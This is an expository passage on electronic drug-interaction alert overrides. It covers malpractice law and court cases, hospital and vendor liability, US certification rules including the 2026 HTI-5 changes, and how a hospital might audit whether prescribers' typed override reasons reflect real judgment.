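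A typed fact would lose most of its value as evidence if staff learned to paste it. Suppose managers start praising comments that include an INR, and clinicians respond by pasting one into 15% of their reflexive overrides instead of 1%. The likelihood ratio falls from 20 to 1.3, and the probability that a clinician who typed a fact had deliberated falls from 90% to 36%, though the comments look as good as before. An auditor can recover some of the lost value by checking whether the number is correct and recent, and whether the same sentence appears in other patients' records.

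If the alert software inserts the latest INR into the override comment, the record becomes more accurate, but the number is no longer evidence that the doctor looked at it. An override option that orders a blood test is good for the patient and easy to verify, but a doctor can choose it without thinking. A hospital may have to decide whether it wants override reasons to make care safer or to provide evidence that the doctor considered the alert.

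### What malpractice law asks

Courts don't usually need to know whether a doctor deliberated. Ridgely and Greenberg (2012), in *Too Many Alerts, Too Much Liability*, explain that US malpractice law comes mainly from the states, and that a patient who sues has to prove that the physician owed a duty of care and breached it through negligence, that the patient suffered harm, and that the negligence was the proximate cause. The physician has to provide the care that a prudent physician would provide in the same situation, but not superior care. Expert witnesses tell the court what that care would have been.

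In principle, a doctor who overrides an alert is not negligent if a prudent doctor would have prescribed the same drugs and arranged the same follow-up, even if the override was a reflex. Careful thought does not rule out liability for an unreasonable choice. The override reason matters mostly as evidence about whether the doctor breached the duty of care.

Ridgely and Greenberg argue that alert software adds to a physician's legal risk only if it changes the standard of care or captures evidence of negligence that the patient's lawyers would not otherwise have had. A widely accepted practice can become part of the standard of care, so courts might come to expect doctors to use alerts properly. The software could also capture new evidence of negligence in its override log.

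The log can also help the doctor. Wright and colleagues list documentation in case of a malpractice claim as one purpose of override reasons. A reason she recorded when she overrode the alert is harder to dismiss as an excuse than one she gives after the patient has bled. Ridgely and Greenberg also cite a suggestion by Mangalmurti and colleagues that decision support could help physicians defend themselves if it better documents that they followed clinical guidelines.

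Ridgely and Greenberg quote the legal scholars Hoffman and Podgurski, who warn that evidence of ignored alerts may be "compelling proof of physician wrongdoing" when a patient does badly. Ridgely and Greenberg don't think the software creates a wholly new duty, because courts already hold physicians responsible for their own judgment. But they suspect the warning is also right.

Greenberg and Ridgely (2011), in *Clinical Decision Support and Malpractice Risk*, point out that too many warnings may increase physicians' malpractice risk. In a longer article, they call this a "Catch-22" because physicians cannot pay attention to every warning, while the system compiles evidence that it gave the warnings and physicians ignored them.

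Requiring a reason for each override could reduce or increase a doctor's legal risk. If a doctor has overridden 2,000 alerts in a year, her lawyer can argue that no prudent physician reads them all, and an expert might well agree. A recorded reason weakens this argument because it suggests that she read the alert at issue. If she gave the same reason all 2,000 times, the patient's lawyer can also use the log to argue that she never considered any of the alerts.

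### A promise that nobody kept

The family doctor from the earlier example typed, "Took both last year without trouble. Will check INR Friday." The comment's effect on a lawsuit would depend on what happened next.

Suppose the laboratory checks the INR on Friday, the result is high, and the doctor lowers the warfarin dose at once, but the patient still bleeds. The doctor's override comment and the test result would be a good defense, because they show a plan made before the harm and carried out on time.

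Suppose nobody checks the INR and the patient bleeds the following week. The patient's lawyer can show that the doctor knew of the risk, named the precaution and failed to take it. If she had left the reason blank, the lawyer would have had to rely more on experts to show that a prudent doctor would have ordered the test. The false statement about last year could hurt her too, because it suggests that she didn't check the medication history.

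If the patient bleeds on Thursday, the failure to do the test promised for Friday matters less because it did not cause the bleeding. The lawyer would have to argue instead that Friday was too late for the test, or that the doctor should have chosen another antibiotic.

Doctors probably often break these promises, judging by the Boston charts. A doctor who worries about lawsuits is better protected by making the promise and ordering the test immediately than by giving a vague reason or none, though being vague might seem safer. A blank also looks bad if the alert named the exact injury the patient later suffered.

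### What the courts had decided by 2012

Ridgely and Greenberg searched two national databases of jury verdicts, settlements and arbitration for malpractice cases over drug interactions and found very few. One database returned 22 results for drug interactions, of which perhaps six to eight were malpractice claims against physicians over an interaction. The other returned four results, none relevant. By comparison, a search for the phrase "medical malpractice" returned more than 10,000 results.

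A search of verdict databases that combined terms for decision support, guidelines, drug alerts and electronic records with terms for medical error and liability found only two somewhat relevant cases. In one, a computerized testing system wrongly classified a high result as an error and didn't report it to the physician, and the patient died. The other concerned an electronic record that could not be amended, and the doctor won.

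Appellate decisions matter more for the law because they set precedents for later cases. The search of appellate and other published decisions found one case, *Kasongo v. United States* (2007), about a patient who developed lactic acidosis, a dangerous buildup of acid, while taking HIV drugs. The clinic had guidelines warning of this side effect in binders at every nursing station, and the nurses testified that they did not know whether they had consulted them. The court found the clinic liable for not diagnosing and treating the condition in time, but did not discuss how the guidelines affected its decision.

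Two Louisiana appeals, *Fournet v. Roule-Graham* (2001) and *Jones v. Bick* (2004), involve something closer to an overridden alert. According to Ridgely and Greenberg, a physician in these cases failed to meet the standard of care by not considering warnings in the *Physicians' Desk Reference*, a reference book on drugs. They infer that a court would be even more likely to find a physician liable if the warning had appeared on screen during prescribing.

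That inference is reasonable, since a doctor can more easily claim not to have seen a page in a book than an alert. But unlike a book, the software may interrupt her dozens of times a day, usually needlessly, so a court might accept that a prudent doctor would miss one warning among so many.

The best-known drug interaction case, over the death of Libby Zion in New York in the mid-1980s, set no precedent on interactions. Ridgely and Greenberg report that the trial court found the doctors negligent and exonerated the hospital, and that nobody appealed. The controversy still led to legislation in New York and to limits on trainee doctors' working hours across the country.

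None of these decisions depended on an override reason. The searches ended by early 2012, so they can't show whether a court has considered one since. The lack of cases also doesn't mean that overriding alerts is legally safe, because most patients who suffer a medical error never sue. Ridgely and Greenberg report that only about 20% of those who do sue win, based on California verdicts. They also do not know how complete the verdict databases are.

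### What hospitals and vendors have at stake

A hospital can be liable for its own failings as well as for those of the doctors it employs. Its duties under the doctrine of corporate negligence include maintaining safe equipment and enforcing adequate rules for patient care. The patient has to show that the hospital knew or should have known about the flaw that caused the injury.

Override reasons could help to prove that a hospital knew, or should have known, that an alert was faulty. If forty clinicians have typed that an alert misfires, and the hospital has stored their comments without reading them, a lawyer could argue that it should have known. The argument would be stronger if prescribers had learned to dismiss the alert because it was usually wrong, and then dismissed it when it was right. Hospitals that read the comments and repair their alerts would be in a better legal position.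 Ridgely and Greenberg recommend that hospitals look for software problems and fix them promptly, though they don't discuss typed comments.

Hospital policies can create liability too. Many doctors who work in US hospitals are independent contractors, which normally shields the hospital from responsibility for their negligence. Hoffman and Podgurski argue that a hospital may lose some of this protection if it sets rules for how those doctors use the record software. Requiring a meaningful reason for every override might have this effect, particularly if staff are known to ignore the rule.

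Vendors' lawyers warn them that they could be sued over an interaction that the software left out, so vendors include far too many, and their contracts often stop hospitals from changing the severity levels. This causes some of the pointless alerts that lead clinicians to record pointless reasons. The vendors' fear may be misplaced, because a patient could argue that software with so many warnings is defective by design. Ridgely and Greenberg admit that it isn't clear which risk is greater.

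An override reason may protect the software vendor more reliably than it protects the doctor. Prescription drug makers can usually meet their duty to patients by warning the prescriber, whom the law calls a "learned intermediary", and Ridgely and Greenberg think it reasonable to assume similar protection for makers of alert software. A logged reason, even one entered without thought, is evidence that the warning reached the doctor.

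Ridgely and Greenberg propose that national medical and pharmacy organizations endorse a shorter list of clinically significant interactions. If many did, courts would probably treat the list as part of the standard of care, which would reduce the legal risk of leaving other interactions out. A doctor who overrode an alert from the short list would need to explain the decision more fully, but she would have more time to do so because she would see fewer alerts.

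### What US certification rules require

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), a US federal agency, certifies electronic record software. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programs. The program's rules on decision support date back to 2012 (Federal Register, 2025). ONC revised them in 2015 and let the old version expire on January 1, 2025. The replacement, 45 CFR 170.315(b)(11), includes a provision on user feedback.

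ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2024), the text of the regulation, requires certified software to let users provide electronic feedback on "evidence-based decision support interventions". ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) describes these as tools that follow written rules, often based on clinical guidelines. The feedback provision does not cover tools based on machine learning, which belong to a separate category of "predictive" interventions.

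The feedback data must include at least six items, according to ONC's *9 Key Functionalities and Requirements of the New (b)(11) DSI Criterion* (2024):

- the intervention;
- the action taken;
- the user's feedback, "if applicable";
- the user;
- the date;
- the location.

If the provision covered the family doctor's warfarin alert, the record would identify the alert, the override, the doctor, the date, the clinic and any feedback she gave. It would be good evidence that the software displayed the alert and that she responded to it. The words "if applicable" allow a record with no feedback.

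The provision requires software to be able to collect feedback, but it doesn't oblige clinicians to give any, and it includes no list of override reasons. It applies only to interventions selected through a particular part of the regulation, so a hospital can't assume it covers every drug alert.

Vendors can comply without asking for an override reason. *Submit feedback on Clinical Decision Support (CDS)*, a help page for Ontada's record software, describes a feedback form that clinicians open from a menu at the top of the screen. They answer some questions and can add comments, and users with permission can read the submissions in a report.

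A clinician who opens this form has made an effort to complain, so the comments may be more thoughtful than those typed to get past an alert. They will probably also be much rarer, as on the separate feedback pages at Mass General Brigham and Vanderbilt. The form is better suited to finding faulty alerts than to documenting why a doctor overrode a warning for a particular patient.

### The changes of late 2026

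ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), a final rule known as HTI-5 and published on October 28, cuts back the certification program by removing or revising many of its requirements. Most of the rule takes effect on December 28, so the old requirements still apply in early December.

HTI-5 removes paragraphs (iv), (v) and (vi) of the decision-support criterion, which required developers to display information about their predictive tools and manage the tools' risks (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). The feedback provision is in paragraph (ii), which Pennic does not list among the removals, so it appears to survive.

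Developers might keep feedback forms even if ONC later dropped the provision. When the agency proposed to stop certifying lists of patients' implanted devices, it argued that developers were unlikely to remove the function, because removal would be costly and against their customers' interests. ONC made no such prediction about feedback forms.

The removal of the requirements for predictive tools indirectly affects audits of override reasons. Since January 2025, developers had been required to disclose 31 facts about each tool, including its funding, training data and performance. ONC concluded that clinicians rarely opened this information during care, but Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) argues that its real readers were the hospital staff who choose and oversee such tools. An auditor needs some of the same information, because "inaccurate warning" is a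 much more believable reason for dismissing an alert that is wrong nine times in ten than for dismissing one that is nearly always right.

Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to put the 31 facts into their purchase contracts and to keep their own records of which alerts staff override, which outputs they reverse and how long each review takes. It illustrates the value of such records with a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and clinicians' review of the rest raised the approval rate to 84%.

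Those figures are good evidence that human review changed decisions, which a log full of "Clinician Reviewed" could not show. They don't show that the reviewers weighed each request or decided correctly. A hospital that followed the article's advice would also have to record the override reason and the outcome, since neither is on the article's list.

### An audit that would carry more weight

A hospital that wants to know whether prescribers use judgment when they override the warfarin alert could combine several kinds of evidence. Researchers have used most of these kinds separately, but nobody seems to have tested them together.

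The audit would start with a random sample of overrides from all prescribers, not only from those who override the most. It should also include orders that prescribers canceled after seeing the alert, because some of their best decisions are cancellations, which leave no override reason. With 200 overrides, the hospital could estimate the share of accurate reasons to within about seven percentage points.

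Reviewers would first judge whether each override was appropriate, without knowing the recorded reason (which influenced the verdicts in Boston) or whether the patient came to harm. They would then compare the reason with the chart and mark each factual claim as confirmed, contradicted or impossible to check, since an incomplete chart is a poor basis for calling someone dishonest.

To measure follow-through, a hospital could have a computer check every override, rather than a sample, for an INR result within a deadline set in advance, such as five days. The hospital should then compare prescribers who promised to monitor with those who overrode the same alert without promising to. Suppose that 60% of patients in the first group and 55% in the second had an INR on time (again, invented figures). Most of the tests would then have happened without the promise, and a follow-through rate of 60%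 would greatly exaggerate its effect.

The audit should also test whether prescribers override fewer warfarin alerts when the patient is at higher risk. The alert is more urgent when the patient's INR is already high, so prescribers who consider the patient should cancel or change more orders in those cases. If they override 95% of the alerts whether the INR is 2 or 5, their reasons deserve little trust, however well written. If the override rate falls from 90% at an INR of 2 to 40% at an INR of 5, at least some prescribers are considering the patient. This comparison can't identify which individual overrides involved thought, but it doesn't depend on what prescribers typed, and they can't easily fake a good result without giving patients better care.

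Dwell time is more useful in this comparison than on its own, because a short time may mean either habit or expertise, as the timing studies found. But if the same prescribers spend two seconds on the alert when the INR is normal and ten when it is high, they are probably noticing the difference.

Access logs can supplement the override reason by showing what the clinician looked at. Hospitals already record who opens which parts of a patient's record, mainly to protect privacy. An auditor could check whether the prescriber opened the INR result or the medication history within ten minutes of the alert. This would be most informative when she chose a stock code, because the code gives little information. If she typed the correct INR, she probably had to look it up, so the log mostly repeats that evidence and the auditor should not count it twice.

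A missing entry in the access log is weaker evidence. The doctor may have seen the INR that morning, heard it from a nurse, or read it on the alert itself or on a colleague's screen. Even when the log shows that she opened the result, that doesn't prove she read it.

### Cost, intrusion and defensive notes

Chart checks take the most staff time. If each review took 15 minutes, 200 overrides would take 50 hours, and having a second reviewer read a quarter of them would add 12.5 hours. A hospital could manage that once a year for a few dangerous drug pairs, but not for every alert. The computerized parts take little work to repeat once a hospital has built them, though matching alert logs, orders and access logs requires skilled staff.

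Reviewers can use an audit of this size to judge an alert or a hospital, but rarely an individual clinician. If they check eight overrides by one doctor and find that she did what she promised in four, her true rate of keeping such promises could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 84%, so ranking doctors by this rate would mostly reflect luck.

Staff may reasonably object to an employer timing their clicks and checking which pages they opened. A hospital could tell staff exactly what it collects, report results by alert or department, and keep the data out of disciplinary proceedings. Even then, it may be unable to promise that lawyers will never see the data.

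Auditing override reasons can create legal risk for the hospital itself. In the Libby Zion case, the pretrial disputes that reached the appeals court were about whether evidence of the hospital's own quality-improvement work was admissible. If an audit finds hundreds of overrides where clinicians wrote that they would monitor the patient but didn't, the hospital knows about a danger, and a patient harmed a year later could ask what it did in response. Avoiding such audits, as some managers might prefer, is also risky because a hospital can be liable for problems it should have known about.

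Clinicians who know about the audit may change what they do to satisfy the auditor. They might paste in laboratory values, leave the alert open for a few extra seconds or click on the INR result without reading it. Some might order blood tests that the patient doesn't need. These habits would make the records look better but weaken them as evidence, as the pasted facts did in the numerical example. They would also take time away from patients.

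The hospital can limit the damage by setting no targets for comment length, dwell time or pages opened. It should act instead on measures of care that helps patients, such as whether a person on warfarin had an INR check within five days of starting the antibiotic, because a doctor can improve that measure only by getting the blood tested.
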